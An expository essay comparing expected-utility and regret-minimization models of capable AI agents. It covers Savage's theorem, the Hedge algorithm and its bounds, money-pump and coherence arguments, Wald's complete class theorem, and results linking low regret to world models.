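# Are capable AI systems better modeled as regret minimizers or as expected-utility maximizers?

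## Expected utility and regret as two models of an agent

Expected utility is the standard model of how an agent chooses among actions whose results it cannot foresee. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number to how good each outcome would be, then takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. The regret model comes from work on repeated decisions. It also uses numbers for outcomes, but it has no probabilities and describes the agent only by its results. Over many rounds, the agent scores nearly as well as the best policy in some comparison class would have scored on the same rounds. The shortfall is the agent's regret.

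Many arguments about how very capable AI systems would behave start from the expected-utility model. If the regret model fits such systems better, those arguments may need other premises or fail.

### Beliefs, utilities and Savage's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Without the umbrella, the stroll is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. With the umbrella, it is comfortable either way. Suppose the walker values these outcomes at 3 (very comfortable), 2 (comfortable) and 0 (miserable). This assignment of numbers is a utility function. Suppose also that the walker, before looking at the sky, gives rain a probability of 20%. This is a prior, which is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible environments before it has any evidence.

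The expected utility of an act f is the utility of its outcome in each state s, weighted by the probability of that state and added up:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, compared with 2 for carrying it, so the walker leaves it at home. This is the walker's best response, the action with the highest expected utility given the current prediction. A dark sky would raise the probability of rain, and if it rose above one in three, the best response would be to take the umbrella.

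So far we have taken the probabilities and utilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started with only an agent's preferences between acts. He proved that if those preferences satisfy his axioms, there is a probability distribution over states and a utility function over outcomes such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The probability distribution is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

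Preferences can reveal beliefs. If someone can bet on heads or on tails for the same prize, strictly prefers to bet on heads, and cares about the coin only because of the prize, then they think heads is more likely. Savage's axioms make this inference work in general. They require that the agent can rank all acts without cycles. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect how the agent ranks the two acts. The ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state occurs, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Two further axioms, included mostly for mathematical reasons, require that the agent is not indifferent between everything and that the states can be divided finely enough that changing the outcome on one small piece never reverses a strict preference.

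The theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including "acts" that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

### Payoffs judged in hindsight

Suppose now that the walker goes out every day for years and has no idea how the weather works. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook on such problems, trace their study to Blackwell, Hannan and Robbins in the 1950s. The book does not assume that a random process generates the sequence of events. The mechanism is unknown and may be deterministic, random or even adversarial. Without probabilities, there is no expected loss to minimize. There is also no obvious standard of good performance, because a forecaster who loses on most days may be bad at forecasting or may have faced a sequence that no one could have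 predicted well.

Their solution is to supply the standard from outside. One picks a comparator class, a set of actions or policies against which to judge the agent in hindsight. If the class consists of the fixed actions, the result is external regret, which Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2006), in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, describe as the difference between the payoff of the forecasting strategy and that of the best action. Written out for T rounds, with sₜ for the state in round t and aₜ for the agent's action:

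Regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, sₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, sₜ)

Both sums use the same states. This is harmless when the state is the weather, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. But if an opponent would have played differently against a different strategy, we need policy regret, which accounts for the opponent's reaction.

An agent is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply this definition to language models in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* and require it to hold for every possible sequence of losses, not just typical ones.

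An agent's regret depends on the comparator class. Over two rainy days followed by a sunny one, always carrying the umbrella earns 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and never carrying it earns 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, so the best fixed action earns 6. A walker who foresaw each day's weather would earn 7. If the class contained every possible sequence of choices, the agent would be measured against perfect foresight, which no agent could come close to matching on unpredictable weather. Results about regret therefore always use a restricted class.

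### How Hedge works

The obvious strategy, taking whichever action has earned the most so far, can fail in every round if the payoffs alternate in the wrong rhythm. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that every deterministic strategy has this weakness. An adversary can work out the agent's next action, give it a payoff of 0, and give every other action a payoff of 1, so the agent earns nothing. With two or more actions, there is at least one that the agent chooses in at most half of the rounds, so always taking that action would have earned an average of at least half a point per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's regret is at least 5,000.

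An agent can avoid this problem by randomizing. Freund and Schapire's Hedge (1997), the standard no-regret algorithm, keeps a weight for each action and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies every action's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff the action earned or would have earned. If each unit of payoff doubles the weight, the walker's payoffs of 0, 2 and 3 multiply the weights by 1, 4 and 8.

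| Day | Weights before the choice (umbrella, none) | Probability of umbrella | Weather | Payoffs (umbrella, none) | Hedge's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | rain | 2, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | rain | 2, 0 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 16, 1 | 16/17 | dry | 2, 3 | 2.06 |

Hedge earns 4.66 in expectation, while taking the umbrella every day earns 6, so Hedge's regret is 1.34. Most of that regret comes from day 1, when Hedge had no past data. After the dry day, Hedge multiplies the weights by 4 and 8, which makes them 64 and 8, and the probability of taking the umbrella falls from 16/17 to 8/9.

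For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret of exponential weighting over T rounds with N actions is at most √((T/2) ln N). The same bound holds for payoffs between 0 and 1, because a loss is 1 minus a payoff and the 1s cancel when regret is computed as a difference in losses. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round. With 1,000 actions over the same number of rounds, it rises only to about 186.

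The proof is short enough to sketch. Let each action's weight be e^(η × its total payoff so far), where η is the learning rate, the speed at which the weights move. After T rounds the sum of the weights is at least the weight of the best action alone. The sum also started at N, and an inequality of Hoeffding's limits its growth in any round to a factor of e^(ηg + η²/8), where g is Hedge's expected payoff in that round. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives:

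best action's total − Hedge's expected total ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term accounts for regret from learning slowly, and the second for regret from overreacting to noise. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) sets η to √(8 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal and their sum the bound above. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this η is about 0.024, so a full point of payoff raises a weight by only 2.4%. The doubling in the umbrella example is far too large a step for a long run.

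This argument requires no statistical assumptions. The payoffs must lie in a known range, the agent must learn after each round what every action would have earned, and the environment must set the payoffs before the agent randomly draws its action, though it may use the agent's probabilities to set them. An agent that does not know T in advance can lower η over the rounds, which roughly doubles the bound. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took does somewhat worse. Cesari and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Hedge and Exp3 for sequential decision-making*, analyze a variant for this case called Exp3 and obtain a bound of √(2TN ln N), about 167 in the running example.

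No algorithm can guarantee a regret much lower than 59. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and gives one point for each correct guess. Every algorithm earns 5,000 points in expectation, but always guessing whichever side came up more often would have earned about 5,040 on average. So every algorithm has a regret of at least about 40 on some sequence. In general, an algorithm that makes no assumptions about the environment can't guarantee regret below order √T.

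### What the regret model keeps of Savage's representation

Savage's representation has two parts, probabilities over states and utilities over outcomes. The regret model drops the probabilities but keeps the utilities. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026), which studies when a model trained to predict sequences also yields low regret, assumes a utility function that is known to everyone and fixed over time. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi likewise score their forecaster by a fixed loss function. Regret can't be calculated without such a function, so switching to the regret model removes the need for a prior but does not by itself let us describe an agent without attributing goals to it.

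Regret depends on the differences between utilities as well as their order. If the walker's value for a very comfortable stroll rises from 3 to 10, the order of the three outcomes stays the same. But over the rainy, rainy and dry days, going without the umbrella now earns 10 and taking it earns 6, so the best fixed action changes. Doubling all the utilities and adding 5 doesn't change the best fixed action, because the regret doubles and the 5s cancel. Regret therefore makes sense on the kind of scale that Savage's theorem provides, where differences have meaning.

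The usual way to construct such a scale is through gambles. Suppose the walker is indifferent between a comfortable stroll for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of a very comfortable stroll and a one-third chance of a miserable one. The comfortable stroll then sits two thirds of the way up the scale, which is why its payoff is 2. These chances are part of the lottery, not the agent's beliefs about the weather, so this method does not reintroduce a prior. Most engineering applications can skip this step because someone has already specified the payoffs as money, clicks or points. External regret also makes the separate assumption that a history is worth the sum of its payoffs over rounds, whereas Savage's outcomes could be whole lifetimes, valued in any way.

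Hedge's weights closely resemble a Bayesian prior. De Rooij and colleagues point out that if each action is a statistical hypothesis, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and η is 1, then Hedge's weights are exactly the probabilities that a Bayesian would have after seeing those data. Hedge can also begin with unequal weights, as in the version in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022).

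Outside that special case, the weights do not describe the world. A weight of 16/17 on the umbrella is the probability of carrying it, not the chance of rain. An expected-utility maximizer with these utilities would always carry the umbrella if the chance of rain were above one third. The guarantee also does not require the starting weights to be right in any sense. If the best action starts with a share w of the total weight, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the proof, so a bad start raises the regret, but the average regret still goes to zero as long as w is above zero.

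### Other meanings of "regret"

Three other ideas go by the same name, and results about one of them often do not carry over to the others.

Minimax regret is a rule for a single decision, with no repeated rounds or learning. It measures how far each act falls short of the best act in each state, then selects the act whose worst shortfall is smallest. Going without the umbrella falls short by 2 if it rains, and carrying it falls short by 1 if it stays dry. The rule selects the umbrella whatever the forecast, whereas the walker who maximizes expected utility with a 20% prior on rain leaves it at home. The rule's ranking of two acts can also change when a third becomes available.

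Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments drawn from a prior. It measures how well an agent learns if the prior describes how its environments arise, so it belongs to the expected-utility model as much as to learning theory. Park and colleagues mention an earlier language-model agent with a Bayesian regret guarantee for stationary and random environments, and distinguish it from their own tests, where losses may be arbitrary.

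In the "regret theory" of human choice, regret is a feeling, and people may avoid a choice they expect to be sorry about. Economists have used this to explain departures from expected utility. The best-known departure is Maurice Allais's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with 100 lottery tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets that pay the same either way, so no utility function fits both preferences. A common explanation is that ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for sure. External regret involves no such feeling, and an algorithm can have low regret without representing regret anywhere.

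### What "better modeled" can mean

A single agent can fit both models, so which one is better depends on what the description is for. Hartline calls no-regret a lower bound on rationality, because an agent that rationally best-responds also satisfies it. Mohri and colleagues state as a lemma that an agent that best-responds to the true distribution of states has an expected regret of at most zero. This holds against any fixed action chosen in advance. If one instead picks the comparison action after seeing the states, the agent that knows the coin is fair still has its 40 points of regret over 10,000 tosses, but its average regret per toss approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

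One purpose of modeling an agent is to predict what it will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. The expected-utility model is much more specific here, because a prior and a utility function together determine the agent's choice from any menu, apart from ties. A regret bound doesn't determine any single choice, so an agent with a regret of at most 59 over 10,000 rounds might take the best fixed action throughout or spend several dozen rounds on the worst one. But the bound does constrain long-run behavior. Hartline notes that if all the players in a repeated game have vanishing external regret, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. According to Park and colleagues, economists have also used no-regret learning to explain how people bid and play, with some experimental support.

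Either model could also be used to describe the process inside the agent, but this takes more evidence than a fit to the agent's behavior. Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that these need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might match the agent's psychology better, though inference to the best explanation still seems to favor treating them as real. Meacham and Weisberg disagree in *Rejecting Representationalism*, arguing that such theorems cannot characterize degrees of belief and utilities at all. Low regret does not identify the agent's inner process either. Hedge uses exponential weights, but an algorithm without them has nearly the same regret bound. It gives each action a random bonus at the start, then always picks the action with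 the best total so far, including the bonus.

Engineers may also want a model for stating what a design guarantees. An expected-utility maximizer does best on average if environments occur with the frequencies in its prior, but the theorem guarantees nothing if they do not. Hedge's bound holds on every sequence of bounded payoffs, but it is relative to the comparator class. If every fixed action does badly, an agent can do just as badly and have no regret.

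## The case for the expected-utility model

The usual argument that very capable AI systems will maximize expected utility starts from the losses that other kinds of agents can suffer. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it, and people who work on AI safety now call it the coherence argument. Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets it out in three steps before attacking it:

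1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So such systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The conclusion is only about behavior.

### How a money pump works

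A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off overall. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of an agent that will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. After three trades it has an apple again but is three pennies poorer. After a thousand cycles it has lost £30, when it could have kept the apple and the money by refusing every trade.

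An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump. It knows that if it trades the banana for the carrot, it will then trade the carrot for the apple. It prefers the banana to the apple, so it keeps the banana. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that know every trade in advance, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) covers them in detail.

The link from such losses to expected utility is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. It resembles Savage's theorem but takes the probabilities as given. An agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

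- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third lottery instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough, and loses to B when C is likely enough.

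*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* gives the standard argument, which joins two claims. Anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility violates an axiom of expected utility theory, and anyone who violates an axiom is disposed to make a sequence of choices sure to leave them worse off than they could have been.

The fruit trader's preferences violate transitivity, but a simple money pump also works on the Allais preferences, which violate independence. Suppose an agent holds tickets 1 to 34 out of 100, each worth $2,400 if it wins. It would rather have only tickets 1 to 33 at $2,500 each, so it pays a cent to switch, which makes ticket 34 worthless. The organizer then announces whether the winning ticket is among the original 34. If it isn't, the agent has paid a cent for nothing. If it is, the agent now has 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. The other Allais choice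 suggests that the agent values certainty enough to pay a second cent to go back to a sure $2,400. In both cases it would have done better to keep its original tickets.

### Thornley's objection

According to EJT, nobody has proved the first step of the coherence argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to expected utility but do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern bets that lose money whatever happens, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem is about dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money pumps, which work only on agents that choose in certain ways.

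EJT focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. An agent that still has no preference after the dollar is added has what he calls a preferential gap. Its preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them.

There is a money pump for this agent as well. The agent starts with the egg, trades it for the album, and then trades the album and a dollar for the egg. Its preferences allow both trades, which leave it a dollar poorer than if it had kept the egg.

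But nothing forces the agent to make both trades. EJT proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this rule never makes it act against a preference. Anything worse than a forbidden option is also worse than the option already turned down, so the rule forbids it too, and the agent never has to pass up a forbidden option for a worse one. Some option is always permitted, because an agent that looks ahead would not have given up the egg if all its later options were worse than the egg.

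Many replies to the post objected to its title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about some kind of coherence. EJT answered that people may use the phrase "coherence theorem" as they like, but the first step of the argument still has no proof. He seems to be right on that narrow point. Other replies did more to weaken the wider conclusion that capable agents might be far from maximizing expected utility.

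One commenter argued that an agent that remembers what it has turned down will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. EJT accepted that this happens after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that turns down a safe option for a better gamble, and then loses, should be free to take something slightly worse than the safe option, which the policy forbids. EJT then restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

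Whether the agent foresees every trade also matters. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered a choice of A or C, it takes C. It then pays a penny to move from C to B and another to move from B to A, so it ends up with A minus two pennies when it could have had A for free. An agent that foresaw these offers would take A at once. But EJT conceded that he had become less convinced that foresight is a reasonable assumption for predicting advanced AI, so there may be reason to expect such systems to have transitive preferences after all. Foresight would also lead the agent to pay a penny to take A at the start when the later trades are available, although without them it might have chosen C for free. EJT was inclined to call this irrational, though the agent still avoids dominated strategies.

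If incomplete but transitive preferences are the main exception, the departure from expected utility may be limited. A commenter conjectured that an agent with such preferences behaves as if it randomly picks one utility function from a set, then maximizes it for the rest of the game. EJT replied that this roughly matches a known theorem. Such an agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. If the functions disagree on little, the agent is nearly an expected-utility maximizer, but if its preferences have many large gaps, it could behave quite differently.

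The objection doesn't favor the regret model either, since that model also uses a utility function. If an agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, no pair of utilities describes its preferences, so we can't say how much it regrets choosing one over the other.

### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. He finds a different gap in the first step, in the argument for continuity. Suppose an agent would rather lose a penny than accept any chance of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and also to avoid a risk of one in a billion. This looks strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each payment reduces a risk the agent cares about. Bales suggests that we could assume continuity to keep the model simple, as long as we remember that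 it is an assumption.

The second step of the argument is that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation. Developers work to make systems more competent, competition removes the weaker ones, and AI will probably help with development. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all of this should make systems less exploitable. Bales agrees, but doubts that it will eliminate exploitability entirely.

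His evidence includes institutions that have survived strong competition. One member of a three-person company board may rank three plans X, Y, Z, while another ranks them Y, Z, X and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by majority vote, the same cycle as the fruit trader's. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because nobody exploits such cycles to take their money or because voting has other advantages.

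Immunity to money pumps has limited benefits for an agent. An agent with exploitable preferences loses nothing unless events or an adversary produce the right sequence of trades. An adversary who can't use a money pump can still lie, make threats or rely on superior knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Immunity also takes effort that developers could spend on making the system better at finance, and exact expected-utility maximization is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes finely enough between possible states of the world. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems somewhat toward approximating expected-utility maximizers, mostly in situations that they are likely to meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

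Even full success would tell us little by itself. The fruit trader maximizes expected utility if it values a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. If we may choose any utility function, any behavior maximizes expected utility, because we can give a utility of one to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. Bales therefore thinks that we can make useful predictions only if we have independent grounds for limiting the utility functions. The regret model has the same problem, because every agent has zero regret if we set a payoff of one for whatever it does and zero for everything else.

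### An argument from choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) proves, without using money pumps, that the agents meeting two conditions are exactly the expected-utility maximizers. The paper treats the agent as a retiring leader who must appoint a successor without knowing which decision the successor will face. The first condition is that the leader's choices depend only on the list of lotteries on offer. The second is that if one candidate would bring about the same results as the leader in every situation, the leader appoints that candidate or another who gives the same overall chances of each outcome.

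The second condition excludes, for example, an agent that always takes the first option on the list. Its choices depend only on the list, but if the first candidate is one who behaves differently, the leader appoints that candidate and the organization's behavior changes. The proof generalizes this idea. For many patterns of choice, one can construct two succession problems that offer identical lotteries but require a stable leader to choose differently in each, which an agent that sees only the lotteries cannot do.

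The theorem relies heavily on the condition that choices depend only on the lotteries. EJT's agent violates this condition by also considering options it has turned down, and Hedge violates it by basing its choices on past payoffs. The theorem also takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, so it gives no reason to think that an agent has a prior over unknown environments.

### Wald's complete class theorem

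Abraham Wald's theorem from the 1940s is more relevant to priors. It assumes complete preferences, which is acceptable here because the regret model already assigns a number to every outcome.

*Complete Class* explains the version for finitely many states and actions. A decision rule takes the agent's observations and returns an action, possibly at random, so it has an expected payoff in each state. A rule is undominated if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. The theorem is that a rule is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected payoff for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. Statisticians call such a rule Bayesian.

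Suppose there are two states and three options, with payoffs of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). The first option does not maximize expected payoff under any prior, because at least one of the others always has an expected payoff of 5.5 or more. Neither of the others dominates it, because each pays only 1 in one state. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them does dominate it, because the expected payoff is then 5.5 in both states.

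The proof represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the two states. Because the agent may randomize, the points fill a convex region. An undominated rule lies on the upper-right edge of this region, so we can draw a straight line through its point with the whole region on one side and every point that is better in both states on the other. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two states' probabilities in the prior. In the example, the edge from (1, 10) to (10, 1) corresponds to a probability of one half for each state.

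With infinitely many states, some undominated rules are limits of Bayesian rules but not Bayesian themselves. The standard example is using the sample average to estimate the mean of normally distributed data, with squared error as the loss. No prior makes this estimate optimal, but Bayesian estimates approach it as the prior becomes flatter.

The theorem applies to a repeated decision if we treat each full sequence of weather as one state and each full strategy, including its responses to earlier days, as one decision rule. Any undominated regret minimizer then maximizes expected payoff for some prior over weather sequences. A defender of the expected-utility model could conclude that the regret model is just another way to describe Bayesian agents.

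In the umbrella problem, the theorem excludes no strategy. Hedge gives both actions some probability every day, but a Bayesian randomizes only between actions with equal expected payoffs. Under the fitted prior, carrying the umbrella and leaving it must therefore be equally good after every possible history. With these payoffs, the chance of rain must be exactly one third every day, whatever the weather has been so far. Every strategy then earns an expected 2 per day, including carrying the umbrella only on Tuesdays, so no strategy is dominated. The prior also gives no reason for Hedge to carry the umbrella more often after rain, which is the main thing Hedge does.

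The fitted prior also changes with the payoffs. If a dry walk without the umbrella were worth 10 instead of 3, the fitted chance of rain would be four fifths, even though the walker has seen the same weather.

In other problems the fitted prior also depends on the horizon. Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain each day and loses the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. To minimize its worst-case regret against the best constant forecast, it must give each weather sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any constant forecast gives that sequence. Over two days, this highest probability is 1 for two rainy days and 1/4 for a rainy day followed by a dry one, so after one rainy day the forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. If the problem lasts three days, the probability after one rainy day is 0.795. Under this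 loss the forecasts are the fitted prior's own probabilities, so the forecaster's apparent belief about tomorrow depends on how many days remain to be forecast.

The theorem rules out more strategies when we know something about the environment. If the weather were the same every day, a walker who went without an umbrella on day 2 after rain on day 1 would lose 2 points in the rainy state and gain nothing in the dry one. But the assumption about the weather, more than the theorem, rules out this strategy. When the states include every possible sequence of weather, we may have to know the strategy, the payoffs and the horizon before we can find the prior, and we can't use a prior found this way to predict the strategy.

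### From low regret to a model of the environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger link between regret and beliefs for agents that can achieve many different goals. If such an agent has low enough regret on goals with many steps, anyone can reconstruct an accurate model of its environment from its choices.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing any one of several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Regret here is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible policy for that goal. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time,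 an agent with a 10% failure rate by this measure must succeed at least 72% of the time.

This is a much stricter standard than external regret, and Hedge's guarantee doesn't meet it.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's wrench loosens a certain kind of bolt. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a green button and then having the wrench succeed on at most k of 100 tries, or by pressing a red button and having it succeed on more than k. A robot with low regret must usually press the button for the more likely result. If it presses red for small values of k and switches to green at about k = 30, the wrench works about 30% of the time. Savage's method also infers probabilities from bets, but it recovers whatever beliefs fit the agent's preferences. In this proof, the bound on regret ensures that the inferred probabilities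 are close to the true ones.

For an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, the error in the estimate of a transition probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.075. At a depth of 10,001, it falls to 0.0075. At that depth, even an agent with a failure rate of 90% must reveal this probability to within about 0.022. But for a rare event with p = 0.01, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event is possible.

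Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to reach a state at the next step without revealing how likely that is. They construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probability, so its policy gives no information about that probability.

Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely on a few, which would make the worst-case bound useless. The researchers therefore tested a simpler version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the theorem.

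The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with such a model. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so the theorem would apply equally to a large table of good responses to every goal and history. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's approach, which may assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They also give a version for subjective beliefs. If we assume that the agent has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

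The original proof requires a deterministic agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomize, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The wrench example illustrates why this limit is needed. An agent that presses a button at random has at least half the success rate of the best policy, because the two results are exclusive and cover every case. Its failure rate is therefore at most one half, even though its choices contain no information about the wrench.

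Below that limit, the agent has to favor the more likely result when the difference in probability is large enough. With a failure rate of 10%, it must press the button for the more likely result more than half the time once that result's probability exceeds about 56%. The estimate is less accurate than for a deterministic agent. For p = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 201, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.079, compared with 0.053 from the original theorem.

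Cifuentes also weakens the requirement that the agent be good at every goal of a given depth. The agent only needs to be good at goals that offer just two alternatives, which reduces the number of goals from doubly to singly exponential in the depth. A further extension covers environments that the agent can only partly observe, which Richens and colleagues had left open.

These theorems supply one part of the expected-utility model, because an agent with low regret on enough goals must act on accurate probabilities for its environment. But those probabilities cover only the environment the agent has learned, not all the environments it might have been in, as a prior would. The goals also come from whoever sets the tasks, so an agent could satisfy the theorems and have no preference about which goal it receives.

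## The case for the regret model

Defenders of the regret model argue that an agent in an unfamiliar environment often has no sound basis for choosing a prior, and that it can have a performance guarantee without a prior.

### A guarantee for every sequence of events

An agent that best-responds to a prior is deterministic except when actions tie, so Hartline's argument against deterministic strategies applies to it. Suppose such an agent guesses heads or tails in each round and earns a point for each correct guess. An opponent who knows the agent's prior can predict each guess and show the other side. After T rounds the agent has no points, while always guessing the side that came up more often would have earned at least T/2. Hedge avoids a gap this large by randomizing.

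Learning doesn't help the player. If the player always predicts the side that has come up more often, the two counts never differ by more than one. It then correctly believes that each side comes up about half the time but still gets every guess wrong.

A deterministic algorithm can do worse relative to the best action when there are more actions. Hoefer shows in *Learning and Correlated Equilibria* that any deterministic algorithm can lose in all T rounds while the best of N actions loses in at most T/N. The opponent penalizes only the action the algorithm is about to take, so the T penalties are spread over N actions. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm can lose 10,000 times while some action loses at most 10 times.

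A deterministic rule can still do well if one of a few actions is nearly perfect. Suppose there are N actions and each loss is 0 or 1. Hoefer proves that always taking the action with the fewest losses so far loses at most N times as often as the best action, plus N − 1. If the better of two actions loses 100 times, this rule loses at most 201 times. If the best of 1,000 actions loses 100 times, the bound is above 100,000, which is too high to be useful in a game of 10,000 rounds. Hedge would lose at most about 286 times in expectation in that game.

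Stucchio, in *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, objects that the world is usually indifferent, not hostile. People stop clicking on advertisements for a toy because it has gone out of fashion, not to spite the advertiser. He agrees that randomizing helps against a better-informed opponent, as when a navy whose codes the enemy has broken tells its submarines to attack ships at random. But he asks why an opponent who can predict an agent's strategy couldn't also predict its random number generator.

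Hedge's bound holds even when no opponent is choosing the outcomes, because the opponent only stands for the worst possible sequence. But Hedge can do worse than a simpler method when the world is easy to learn. Suppose a coin lands heads on 70% of independent tosses. A player who always guesses the side that has come up more often so far ends up only about one point behind someone who always says heads. Hedge, with its learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, ends up about 29 points behind.

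In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note that to predict the output of an AI system's random number generator, an opponent would need the system's source code, the exact state of its machine and any random input it receives, such as video. They think AI systems can almost always randomize independently in practice, but they dislike a theory of rational choice that depends on it.

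### Steinhardt's defense and the Bayesian replies

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses regret bounds in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* as part of a broader case against Bayesian modeling. He calls every non-Bayesian method "frequentist", including Hedge and related algorithms.

His main example is a gambler who knows nothing about horses but hears the advice of a billion other people before each race. The gambler can do almost as well as the best of them, no matter how their successes are related or what determines the winners. If the result of each bet varies by at most a dollar, Hedge's bound puts the gambler at most about 3 cents per race behind the best adviser over 10,000 races. The bound stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of advisers, which is only about 21 for a billion people.

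Steinhardt also compares the assumptions and guarantees of the two methods. If some model in its class has a small error, a regret minimizer is guaranteed an error only slightly larger. A Bayesian method is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method, but only if the data came from the prior, which Steinhardt thinks is rarely true. Bayesian methods often work anyway, so he suspects they rely on some other assumption that nobody has stated.

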